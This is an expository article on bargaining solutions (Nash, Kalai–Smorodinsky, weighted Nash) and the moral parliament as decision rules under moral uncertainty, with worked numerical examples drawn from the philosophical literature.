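# Bargaining among possible goals as a decision rule for an uncertain agent

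## Uncertain goals and the theory of bargaining

Bargaining among possible goals is a way for an agent to choose what to do when it does not know which moral theory or goal is right. The agent imagines a subagent for each candidate, who cares only about that candidate, and then does what the subagents would agree on. The method applies formulas from the economic theory of bargaining to a problem from the philosophy of moral uncertainty. The subagents are a device for calculation and need not exist as parts of a mind.

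### Not knowing what matters

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the facts about the nets and the meal, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know what she ought to do.

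Uncertainty about facts is different and better understood. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of packing waterproofs for a walk. If rain is likely enough, packing them is sensible even if the day stays dry. A better forecast would help the walker, but it would not help Alice. The standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty, expected utility theory, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the act with the largest total.

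The same difficulty arises wherever an agent must act on a goal it cannot fully specify, and the moral case has become a model for work on AI. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human values, uses the same elements as the philosophers: a set of ethical theories, a degree of belief in each, and a rule that uses both to rank actions.

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty calls for a special decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their view that what Alice ought to do depends only on the true moral principles and her factual beliefs, not on her moral doubts. Brian Weatherson, who defends this view, argues that a person guided by her moral beliefs as such cares about "doing right" in the abstract when she should care about the children. Opponents answer that Alice cannot look up the true principles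 and still has to decide what to do with the £20. Every bargaining proposal assumes that the opponents are right.

### Two standard rules

Alice's credence in a theory is the probability she gives to its being right. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, expressed as a number on that theory's own scale. Suppose Alice has 40% credence in a demanding theory, on which giving to strangers comes first, and 60% in a lenient theory, on which her own life has first claim on her money. The nets score 10 and the dinner 0 on the demanding theory's scale, while the nets score 0 and the dinner 6 on the lenient theory's scale.

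Under the rule called "my favourite theory", Alice should follow the theory in which she has the highest credence and ignore the rest, so she goes to dinner. The rule is simple and never requires her to compare numbers across theories, but its answer depends on whether she counts similar doctrines as one theory or several. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which approves of the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. Sophie then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different doctrines, and she has 30% credence in each. Both approve of the killing, but the theory that forbids it now has her highest credence, so the rule tells her not to kill.

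Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, tried to fix how theories are counted by treating two theories as one if Alice is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. That leaves most people with a vast number of theories and very little credence in any of them. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 variants of a view that favours the worse-off would have to follow utilitarianism, against the other 98%.

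The rule also takes no account of stakes. An agent following it would choose an act given 51% credence that the act is slightly better than its alternative and 49% credence that it is enormously worse. Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he shows that it can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to every theory the agent gives any credence to. He extends the objection to several other rules that avoid comparing value across theories, so bargaining may face it too.

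Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) treats moral doubt as the walker treats rain. For each option, multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, and add:

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁u₁(A) + p₂u₂(A) + … + pₙuₙ(A)

The nets score 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the dinner scores 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so Alice buys the nets. The choice now depends on both credence and stakes, and splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change it.

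The addition is a problem because the 10 and the 6 come from different scales. If Alice doubles every number on the lenient theory's scale, the theory stays the same, since its ranking and its ratios of differences don't change. But the dinner now comes to 7.2 and wins. MEC therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that some difference in value on one theory's scale is larger or smaller than a difference on another's. The encyclopedia's example is the choice between letting five people die and killing one to save them. For someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, MEC's answer depends on whether four extra deaths are worse on the utilitarian scale than violating the ban is on the other, and it is hard to say what could make either answer to that question true.

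Some philosophers set the exchange rate between theories statistically, for instance by rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same for every theory. The exchange rate then changes from one choice to the next. Others equalise the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options, which requires them to decide how to weight infinitely many options.

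Where comparisons are possible, MEC faces a second objection, called fanaticism. A theory can determine the agent's choice even if she gives it very little credence, because the stakes on that theory are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Even at one chance in a million that they are sentient, the expected number of sentient insects is 10¹³, more than a thousand times the number of people, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. Many readers find this absurd, but it is less clear that it is a mistake, because the known ways of avoiding it also have bad results. For example, an agent who ignores all small probabilities may accept a long series of small risks that together make disaster nearly certain.

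### What a bargaining problem is

An agent with several theories is like a group whose members disagree but can only act together. Voting is one way to model this, and it suits theories that only rank options. Bargaining also uses how much better one option is than another according to each theory, which voting discards.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating in more than one way, and asked what each should expect to get if both are rational and equally skilled at bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep his mathematics but replace the people with moral theories.

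A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. With two subagents, each available option is a point (u₁, u₂) in the feasible set, where u₁ is its value to one subagent and u₂ its value to the other. The set also includes lotteries over these options. In Nash's example, a Mr. Smith expects either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin, and the value of that prospect to him is the average of the values of the two cars. Similarly, a fair coin toss between an option at (1, 0) and an option at (0, 1) is itself an option at (0.5, 0.5). Including all lotteries makes the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

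This step excludes some moral theories. A theory that judges a gamble by its worst possible outcome does not average in this way, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that they do not know how to fit such theories in. (MEC has the same limitation.)

The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of the feasible set, made up of the points from which no subagent can gain without another losing. Any sensible deal lies on this frontier, but that leaves open which point on it to choose.

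The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is what each party gets if there is no deal, and the rules measure gains from it. A party that would lose little from a breakdown has a strong position, so changing d can change the deal. When two people bargain, their actual situation determines d, because each keeps what they brought if they fail to agree. But no breakdown ever occurs between subagents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical" and treat d as something the agent must choose. The candidates range from every subagent's worst outcome to a lottery over which subagent decides.

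### Nash's axioms and his formula

Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. In modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the settlement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same after the parties swap places, both parties gain the same amount.
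- Scale invariance: adding a constant to one party's numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change which option is the settlement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the settlement and the disagreement point remain, the settlement stays the same.

Nash lists only three conditions on the settlement. He had already introduced scale invariance by remarking that a person's utility numbers are fixed only up to changes of scale. For an agent without intertheoretic comparisons, scale invariance is the attractive axiom because it ensures that the doubling that upset Alice's MEC calculation has no effect on the settlement.

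The rule that follows is to choose the feasible point that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among the points at which neither party does worse than at d. With more parties the product has more factors. When credences are unequal, a weighted version raises each gain to the power of the credence.

The proof begins by setting the disagreement point at zero and rescaling both parties' utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would also be feasible, and its product would exceed 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and is symmetric between the parties. If every point in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would force the settlement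 to be (1, 1). The actual feasible set is a part of the square that contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is still the settlement.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. Under the product rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Nash doesn't use the sum to choose between trades because he regards the scale of each man's utilities as arbitrary.

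### The axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky changed

Critics have objected most to the independence axiom. Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that the best outcome a party could get might affect its "levels of aspiration", and so the settlement, even if that outcome is not chosen. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, replaced independence with monotonicity, and proved that these four axioms also determine a unique rule for two parties. Monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows while one party's best possible gain stays the same, the other party does not end up with less.

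Nash's rule can break this requirement. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and a compromise at (0.75, 0.75), with all lotteries among them. Nash's rule chooses the compromise. If we add an option at (1, 0.7), each party's best possible gain stays the same, and the highest available u₂ is at least as high as before for every value of u₁. But Nash's rule now chooses the new option, which has the largest product, 0.7. Adding the option therefore lowers u₂ from 0.75 to 0.7, even though it improved the available opportunities.

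The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the largest gain each party could have without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Call the resulting values b₁ and b₂. The point b = (b₁, b₂) is usually out of reach, since both parties cannot have their best at once. Draw a straight line from d to b and stop at the frontier. There both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

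(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

In the example just given, the settlement moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77) when the new option arrives, so both parties gain. The drawback is that options nobody chooses can now affect the choice. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with the other three axioms.

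A third rule, the egalitarian solution, maximises the smaller of the two gains, which in ordinary cases makes them equal in absolute terms. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes the distinction that matters most for moral uncertainty, between rules that require utilities to be comparable across parties (the egalitarian rule and maximising the sum) and rules that do not (the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions).

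### One budget, four rules

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the bargaining solutions on a problem in which two people divide a pie, one of them with diminishing returns to pie. It translates easily to Alice. Let her divide the £20 as she likes, and let u₁ be the fraction she gives to buy nets. The demanding subagent values every pound given equally, so u₁ is also its utility. The lenient subagent cares about what she keeps, and the first pounds of an evening out matter more than the last, so its utility is the square root of the fraction kept. The frontier is then

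u₂ = √(1 − u₁).

Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0), as if the money would be wasted without a deal, and Alice has 50% credence in each theory. MEC then amounts to maximising u₁ + u₂, provided she treats the two scales as comparable without rescaling.

| Rule | u₁ | u₂ | Sum | Product | Alice gives | Alice gives if the lenient scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum (MEC) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.250 | 0.375 | £15.00 | £0 |
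| Nash | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.244 | 0.385 | £13.33 | £13.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.236 | 0.382 | £12.36 | £12.36 |
| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.236 | 0.382 | £12.36 | £16.57 |

The rules differ because they depend on different features of the frontier. Maximizing the sum depends only on the rate at which one subagent's utility trades off against the other's. Near u₁ = 0.75, a small loss to the demanding subagent gives the lenient one an almost equal gain. Moving further from that point in either direction makes one subagent lose more than the other gains.

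Whether the product rises depends on the percentage changes in the two subagents' gains. At (0.75, 0.50), taking 0.01 from the demanding subagent reduces its gain by 1.3% and increases the lenient subagent's smaller gain by about 2%. The product therefore rises, and further transfers keep raising it until the two percentages are equal, at u₁ = 2/3.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky point depends on the most each subagent could get, which is 1 for both. It lies where the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) meets the frontier, so u₁ = √(1 − u₁), which gives u₁ = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At that point, giving the demanding subagent a further 0.01 would raise its gain by 1.6% and reduce the lenient one's by only 1.3%. Nash's rule makes that trade, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not, because the two subagents would then get unequal fractions of their best possible gains.

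The same picture also illustrates independence. If we remove every option that gives the lenient subagent more than 0.6, the Nash point does not change, because it has u₂ = 0.58 and is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky point moves to about (0.78, 0.47), because the lenient subagent's best possible gain has fallen from 1 to 0.6.

The egalitarian rule agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky in the first calculation only because both subagents' largest gains happen to be 1. The last column separates them. When Alice doubles the lenient scale, the egalitarian answer rises by more than £4 and the largest sum swings from £15 to nothing, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky answers do not move. (Garrido-Merchán writes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up scale invariance. That is a slip: the line to b stretches along with the scale, and it is independence that the solution gives up.)

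Suppose, finally, that Alice cannot divide the money, because the dinner costs the whole £20. The only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and lotteries between them, and both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select a fair coin toss. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects to this with the example of an arbitrator who has one item to award to one of two people. A rational decision maker randomises only when indifferent between the outcomes, but the Nash solution selects the coin toss over both of its possible outcomes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also finds that both solutions violate its rationality condition. When two people toss a coin for an item, the toss at least gives each a fair chance, but Alice has no second person to be fair to, so a defender of bargaining needs some other reason for her to prefer the coin to both the nets and the dinner.

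## The moral parliament

Bargaining entered the debate on moral uncertainty as a picture of a parliament, without Nash's formulas. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, described an idea he was developing with his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in numbers proportional to the agent's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it literally correct.

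He illustrated it with someone who has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. The egoist delegates would get their way on most issues. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on those issues to win concessions on the few they think most important. The person might then donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

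### From metaphor to procedure

Twelve years later, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) made the idea more like a procedure. In the simplest version there are 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. The agent puts a motion before them, such as what to have for dinner. Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense how many decisions to bring at once. The delegates then negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. It is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random, except that the delegate who cast it may have agreed to vote for a compromise.

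The lottery is meant to protect minorities. If the option with the most votes always won, a bloc of 51 delegates would have no reason to bargain with the other 49. When each option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, the 49 can still deny the bloc its favourite almost half the time, so the bloc gains by offering them a compromise.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, study voting by groups of people, and one of their cases shows how far this power extends. Three factions each have a favourite option that the others dislike. The two larger factions like a partial compromise almost as much as their favourites, and a full compromise is acceptable to all three. Suppose the factions are the delegates of three theories, numbering 55, 25 and 20. Each faction values its favourite at 100. The two larger factions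 value the partial compromise at 90 and the full compromise at 85, while the smallest values the full compromise at 90. Each faction values all its remaining options at 0.

| How the delegates vote | Chances of winning | Value to the 55 | Value to the 25 | Value to the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory for its favourite | 55%, 25%, 20% | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| The two larger theories for the partial compromise | 80% partial compromise, 20% the smallest theory's favourite | 72 | 72 | 20 |
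| Everyone for the full compromise | 100% | 85 | 85 | 90 |

The 20 delegates get an outcome they value at 90 because their votes would otherwise take a fifth of the total chance away from everyone else. Under plurality voting, the 55 delegates could choose their favourite and ignore the rest.

The lottery alone does not produce these deals. A delegate who breaks the agreement and votes for their own favourite raises its chance by one percentage point, and if all the delegates do so, the result returns to the first row. Heitzig and Simmons therefore design a ballot on which support for a compromise takes effect only if enough other voters support it too. Newberry and Ord's delegates need an equivalent, such as promises they cannot break.

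### The lottery that never takes place

A real lottery will sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord use a device that Bostrom had already described as "an extra trick". The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the agent then takes whichever option has the most votes. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but this isn't a problem with imaginary delegates because the agent stipulates what they believe.

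The trick can change the outcome only when the delegates remain split, because an option with every vote wins under either rule. In the second row of the table, the smallest theory's delegates expect a 20% chance, but the partial compromise has 80 votes and wins outright. Newberry and Ord say that the parliament would still resist the tyranny of the majority, yet here the minority gets nothing. Heitzig and Simmons argue that any deterministic method that lets the two larger factions secure their compromise also lets them make the third faction's votes irrelevant. With real lotteries, a theory with 20% credence would win about a fifth of the unresolved decisions over time, whereas it might never win one with the trick. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a bargaining rule meant to preserve that kind of proportionality.

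The false belief can also lead to a worse choice than either voting rule would produce if the delegates knew which one applied. A commenter named Harras raised the problem in reply to Bostrom, and it came up again in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 collaborative discussion on the forum LessWrong. Suppose ten theories with 9% credence each have slightly different favourites. Each values its own at 100, the other nine at 99, and another option, X, at 0. An eleventh theory, with 10% credence, favours X. Delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to unite, since nine of the ten theories would lose slightly by settling on another's favourite. So X wins with 10 votes to 9 for each of the others, and the agent does something she is 90% sure is terrible. X would have had only a 10% chance in a real lottery, and the ten theories would have united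 to defeat it if their delegates had known the vote was by plurality.

The "my favourite theory" approach has the same trouble when similar doctrines split the agent's credence. Newberry and Ord think the parliament avoids this problem because delegates vote as individuals, but it does so only if the variants favour exactly the same option. Participants in the 2014 discussion proposed approval voting, in which delegates may support several options, or eliminating options in successive rounds.

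Giving imaginary delegates false beliefs is consistent, but it makes the bargain harder to justify. A bargain has authority over the agent because every theory's delegates would accept it, and these delegates accept it only because they are wrong about what would happen if they refused. An agent who wants their consent to count would have to run the lottery. Heitzig and Simmons's simulations give some idea of how much this would reduce voters' satisfaction. Over more than 2.5 million hypothetical group decisions, they scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for the least-liked option to 100% for the favourite. The average was about 67% under plurality voting, 61% under their own two methods and 57% under a randomly drawn ballot.

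### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in Human Welfare, on which only human well-being matters, 30% in Vertebrate Welfare, on which pigs matter too but clams hardly do, and 10% in Animal Welfare, on which all animals matter. The remaining 20% is in No Pork, an absolute ban on eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Newberry and Ord give no choiceworthiness numbers, so the table uses illustrative ones, on an assumed common scale where each theory's best dish scores 0.

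| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Chance that it is permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | −20 | −20 | −50 | 40% | −18.0 |
| Linguine | −1 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 50% | −2.4 |
| Curry | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | −1.1 |

My favourite theory selects the pie, because Human Welfare has the most credence. "My favourite option", which picks whatever is most likely to be permissible, selects the linguine. This rule avoids the problem of counting theories but still ignores how much is at stake. MEC selects the curry, as Newberry and Ord expect, because curry is the only dish that is not a grave wrong under any theory. This result depends on how the clams are scored. If linguine scored −5 on Animal Welfare, MEC would select it instead.

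Newberry and Ord think that the parliament would probably choose curry as well. Sixty delegates want to steer the others away from pie, ten of those sixty also want to steer them away from linguine, and nobody strongly objects to curry. But curry is the last choice of the 40 Human Welfare delegates. If they all vote for pie, it has a 40% chance of winning, and every vote they move to curry leaves them worse off. To switch, they would need votes on some other motion in return. The procedure allows such trades, and they should ask for few votes because they have little at stake in one dinner.

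If dinner is the only motion, delegates can't offer votes on other motions in exchange. The No Pork delegates, who are indifferent between linguine and curry, could still offer to vote for linguine if some of the 40 did the same, and that deal would lead to linguine. Without a deal, they might side with Animal Welfare, which would leave 40 votes for pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. Under the plurality trick, Kira would then eat the pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong.

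### Straight lines and compromises

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that MEC misses. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, and option B is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second. Each option is a point on a graph whose axes show its value on each theory. Under MEC, points with the same weighted sum are equally good, and they form a straight line whose slope depends on the agent's credences and on the exchange rate between the theories. MEC's choice is the first option that a line of that slope touches as it slides inwards from beyond all the options.

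A compromise at (5, 5) lies below the line from A to B, so MEC never selects it, whatever the weights. If the first theory has weight w and the second 1 − w, A scores 1 + 9w and B scores 10 − 9w. At least one of them always scores 5.5 or more, while the compromise scores 5. A compromise at (6, 6) lies above the line, but MEC selects it only when w is between 0.44 and 0.56. Newberry and Ord conclude that MEC tends towards extremes.

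The width of that range depends on how good the compromise is. At (9, 9) it runs from 0.11 to 0.89, and Newberry and Ord define a good compromise as one that leaves all parties almost as happy as if they had got their way entirely. The parliament would also reject the compromise at (5, 5) if its delegates value gambles by their averages. With 50 delegates on each side, a lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to both sides, so both would refuse a compromise worth 5.

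The parliament does depart from MEC when the compromise lies above the line between A and B. With 70 delegates for the first theory and 30 for the second, the lottery between A and B is worth 7.3 to the first and 3.7 to the second. If all 30 delegates for the second theory and 30 of those for the first switch to the compromise at (6, 6), the values rise to 7.6 and 4.0. The compromise then has 60 votes, so the agent adopts it, whereas MEC with a weight of 0.7 on the first theory selects A. But because the agent adopts the option with the most votes instead of running the lottery the delegates bargained over, the larger side ends up with 6, less than the 7.3 it expected from the original lottery.

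A taste for compromise may not count in favour of bargaining. In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers a donor who cannot tell which of two charities does more good and splits the money between them. People find this just as natural when their doubts are about facts, where bargaining between moral theories gives no reason to split. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can also recommend splitting if each further pound does less good than the last.

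### Rival rules as voting systems

Newberry and Ord also describe rival rules as versions of the parliament. My favourite theory gives the largest party absolute power. My favourite option and MEC are voting systems without deals or tactics. My favourite option is approval voting, in which each delegate endorses every dish they consider permissible, and linguine wins with 50 endorsements. MEC is range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. The dispute over intertheoretic comparisons then becomes a dispute about how delegates may score the options. They might have to use one common scale, or each might have to give 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best.

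If every rule is some kind of parliament, the idea may seem to add little, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. But the translation can show exactly where two rules differ. Heitzig and Simmons write rᵢₓ for the score that voter i gives option x, and pₓ for the option's chance of winning. Range voting chooses the chances that maximise

Σᵢ Σₓ rᵢₓpₓ,

while a method they call the Nash Lottery maximises

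Σᵢ log(Σₓ rᵢₓpₓ).

Adding the logarithms of the voters' expected scores is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so this is Nash's product with a disagreement point of zero. Heitzig and Simmons prove that the logarithm is the only function that distributes power proportionally. If the voters are delegates, a theory's expected score is multiplied in once for each of its delegates, so theories with more credence count for more.

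### Cycles and the missing ideal parliament

Newberry and Ord regard inconsistency across choices as a major theoretical defect of their proposal. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally between three theories. From best to worst, the first ranks the options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The agent's pairwise choices therefore form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox of voting theory. Negotiation cannot help, as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out when he sketched the same case in the 2014 discussion, because a choice between two options leaves no room for compromise. Deciding matters separately can also produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series, a flaw that Gustafsson found in My Favourite Theory.

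Newberry and Ord reply that this problem is nearly unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid, or intransitive. This shows that the rival approaches have problems too, but it gives no reason to prefer circular choices to fanaticism. Newberry and Ord concede that problems like this one push people towards MEC.

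The other objection is that nobody knows what the ideal parliament is. MEC can draw on expected utility theory, but political theory has no equally accepted design for a parliament. Specifying the moral parliament fully may be as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. Newberry and Ord consider this a challenge but not a "knock-out blow".

### Early attempts to fill in the rules

The participants in the 2014 discussion tried to fill some of the gaps in the design. Bostrom had already said that delegates must not blackmail one another, but he could not define blackmail, and he said he had no rule for setting the agenda. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about delegates who make threats to gain leverage. One participant suggested replacing the clever delegates with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler have since proposed the opposite, a parliament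 with AI models as delegates.) Another draft had 100 delegates vote on ten bills in a known order. Critics replied that the delegates would then bargain over the order, and that simultaneous votes would be better.

The parliament has trouble when an agent has only one decision to make, perhaps on her deathbed. Suppose A is vastly worse than B on one theory, but a tiny bit better on a slightly more probable theory. The delegates for the less probable theory have nothing to trade, so the parliament chooses A. One proposal was to add dummy bills that the delegates wrongly believe are real, so that they have something to trade. Another was to make the delegates agree on a policy for all possible decisions before they learn which ones the agent will face.

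Members of two workshops in Boston reported a problem with building such a parliament into an AI. Suppose the AI is designing a more powerful successor, and a majority of its value systems propose one that represents only them. The proposal would pass, and the minority would lose its seats for good. Every voting rule the workshops tried either allowed this or needed a special rule for successors, which the members found hard to write without loopholes. Another participant replied that delegates would agree in advance to ban such proposals if they did not know who would benefit, but conceded that those who expected to make such a proposal first might refuse.

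Several participants gave up on voting and turned to Nash's bargaining solution. Some wanted to start from a lottery weighted by credence and give the theories equal bargaining power. Others preferred a neutral starting point and more bargaining power for theories with more credence. One participant compared the two proposals for credences of 90% and 10%, on a frontier shaped like a quarter circle of radius 1, and reported about (0.95, 0.28) for the lottery and (0.98, 0.16) for the neutral start. The second result is wrong. The correct results are about (0.96, 0.29) and (0.95, 0.32), so the two proposals nearly agree in this example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later also set voting aside and kept only the bargaining.

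## Nash bargaining weighted by credence

Unlike a parliament without fixed procedures, the bargaining rule of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gives an exact answer once the agent has stated her credences, the value of each option on each theory's own scale, and a disagreement point. She can try to estimate the credences and values, but nothing in her situation determines the disagreement point.

### Credence as bargaining power

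The agent chooses the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i, and uᵢ and dᵢ are the values of the option and the disagreement point on that theory's scale. As in Nash's original rule, no subagent may do worse than at the disagreement point.

The exponents give a subagent more bargaining power the more credence the agent has in its theory. Raising a subagent's gain by 1% raises the product by about 0.8% if the agent has 80% credence in that theory, but by about 0.2% if the agent has 20%. When Alice divided her £20 between bed nets and an evening out, she gave £13.33 under the unweighted rule. Under the weighted rule, she gives £11.43 if she has 40% credence in the demanding theory and £3.64 if she has 10%.

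Weighting by credence gives up Nash's symmetry axiom, since subagents with different credences should not gain equally. It keeps scale invariance, so Alice still doesn't need an exchange rate between theories. Greaves adds in her slides that several models in which parties make each other explicit offers lead to the same formula.

Splitting a theory into copies that share its credence doesn't change the result of Nash bargaining, though it can change the choice under "my favourite theory". If the two doctrines that make up Sophie's utilitarianism, with 30% credence each, value her options alike, their subagents have the same gain g. Together they contribute g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6 to the Nash product, the same as a single subagent with 60% credence.

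Taking logarithms gives an equivalent sum, as in the Nash Lottery:

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ − dₙ)

This is a credence-weighted average, as in MEC, but it averages the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a gain doubles, whether from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200, so an extra point raises the logarithm most for the subagent that has gained least. The agent will therefore accept a lower average across theories to avoid doing badly by any one of them, an attitude Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call moral risk aversion.

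### Two options and a lottery

Suppose again that Alice's dinner costs the whole £20, so that she must choose between the nets and the dinner. On each theory's scale, call the worse option 0 and the better one 1. The anti-utopia point, which gives every subagent its worst result, is then (0, 0). If Alice buys the nets with probability q, the demanding subagent gains q and the lenient one gains 1 − q. With credences of 40% and 60%, she maximises

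q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.6,

and the maximum is at q = 0.4. In general, when two theories disagree about two options, the rule selects a lottery in which each option's probability equals the agent's credence in the theory that favours it. That lottery is also the random dictator point, so starting from the random dictator point leads to the same place.

Greaves applies this to someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend refraining, while the weighted Nash rule recommends eating meat with 90% probability. The seriousness of the wrong under the 10% theory makes no difference, because setting each theory's worse option to 0 and its better option to 1 removes that information.

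Adding a third option can restore a definite choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with the disagreement point at (0, 0). The Nash rule selects the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. MEC would select it over the same range if the two scales were comparable as they stand. At 90% credence in the first theory, MEC would select (1, 0) outright, while the Nash rule still gives the compromise a one-third chance.

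### A coin flip in place of a split

When an agent can divide a resource, splitting it is the counterpart of the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed budget for charity and is torn between a theory that puts poverty first and one that puts animal welfare first. Suppose his credences are 60% and 40%, and each pound does as much good as the last. MEC sends the whole budget to one charity unless the two tie. The Nash rule, starting from the anti-utopia point, splits it 60–40, which many donors find natural.

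But the rule ranks a weighted coin flip as high as the split. If James sends everything to the poverty charity with 60% probability and everything to the animal charity otherwise, the expected gains are again 0.6 and 0.4, so the product is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to flip the coin. If they are right, the rule's reason for recommending the split has little to do with why people like it.

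The tie arises because the rule averages over factual chances before applying the logarithm. Suppose one act is worth 5 for certain on both theories, and another is worth 10 on both if a coin lands heads and 0 on both if it lands tails. Measured from (0, 0), the acts have equal products, although on both theories the first is safe and the second is a gamble. MEC also ranks them equally, but it is risk-neutral about which theory is right as well as about factual chances. The Nash rule is risk-neutral only about factual chances and is risk-averse about which theory is right.

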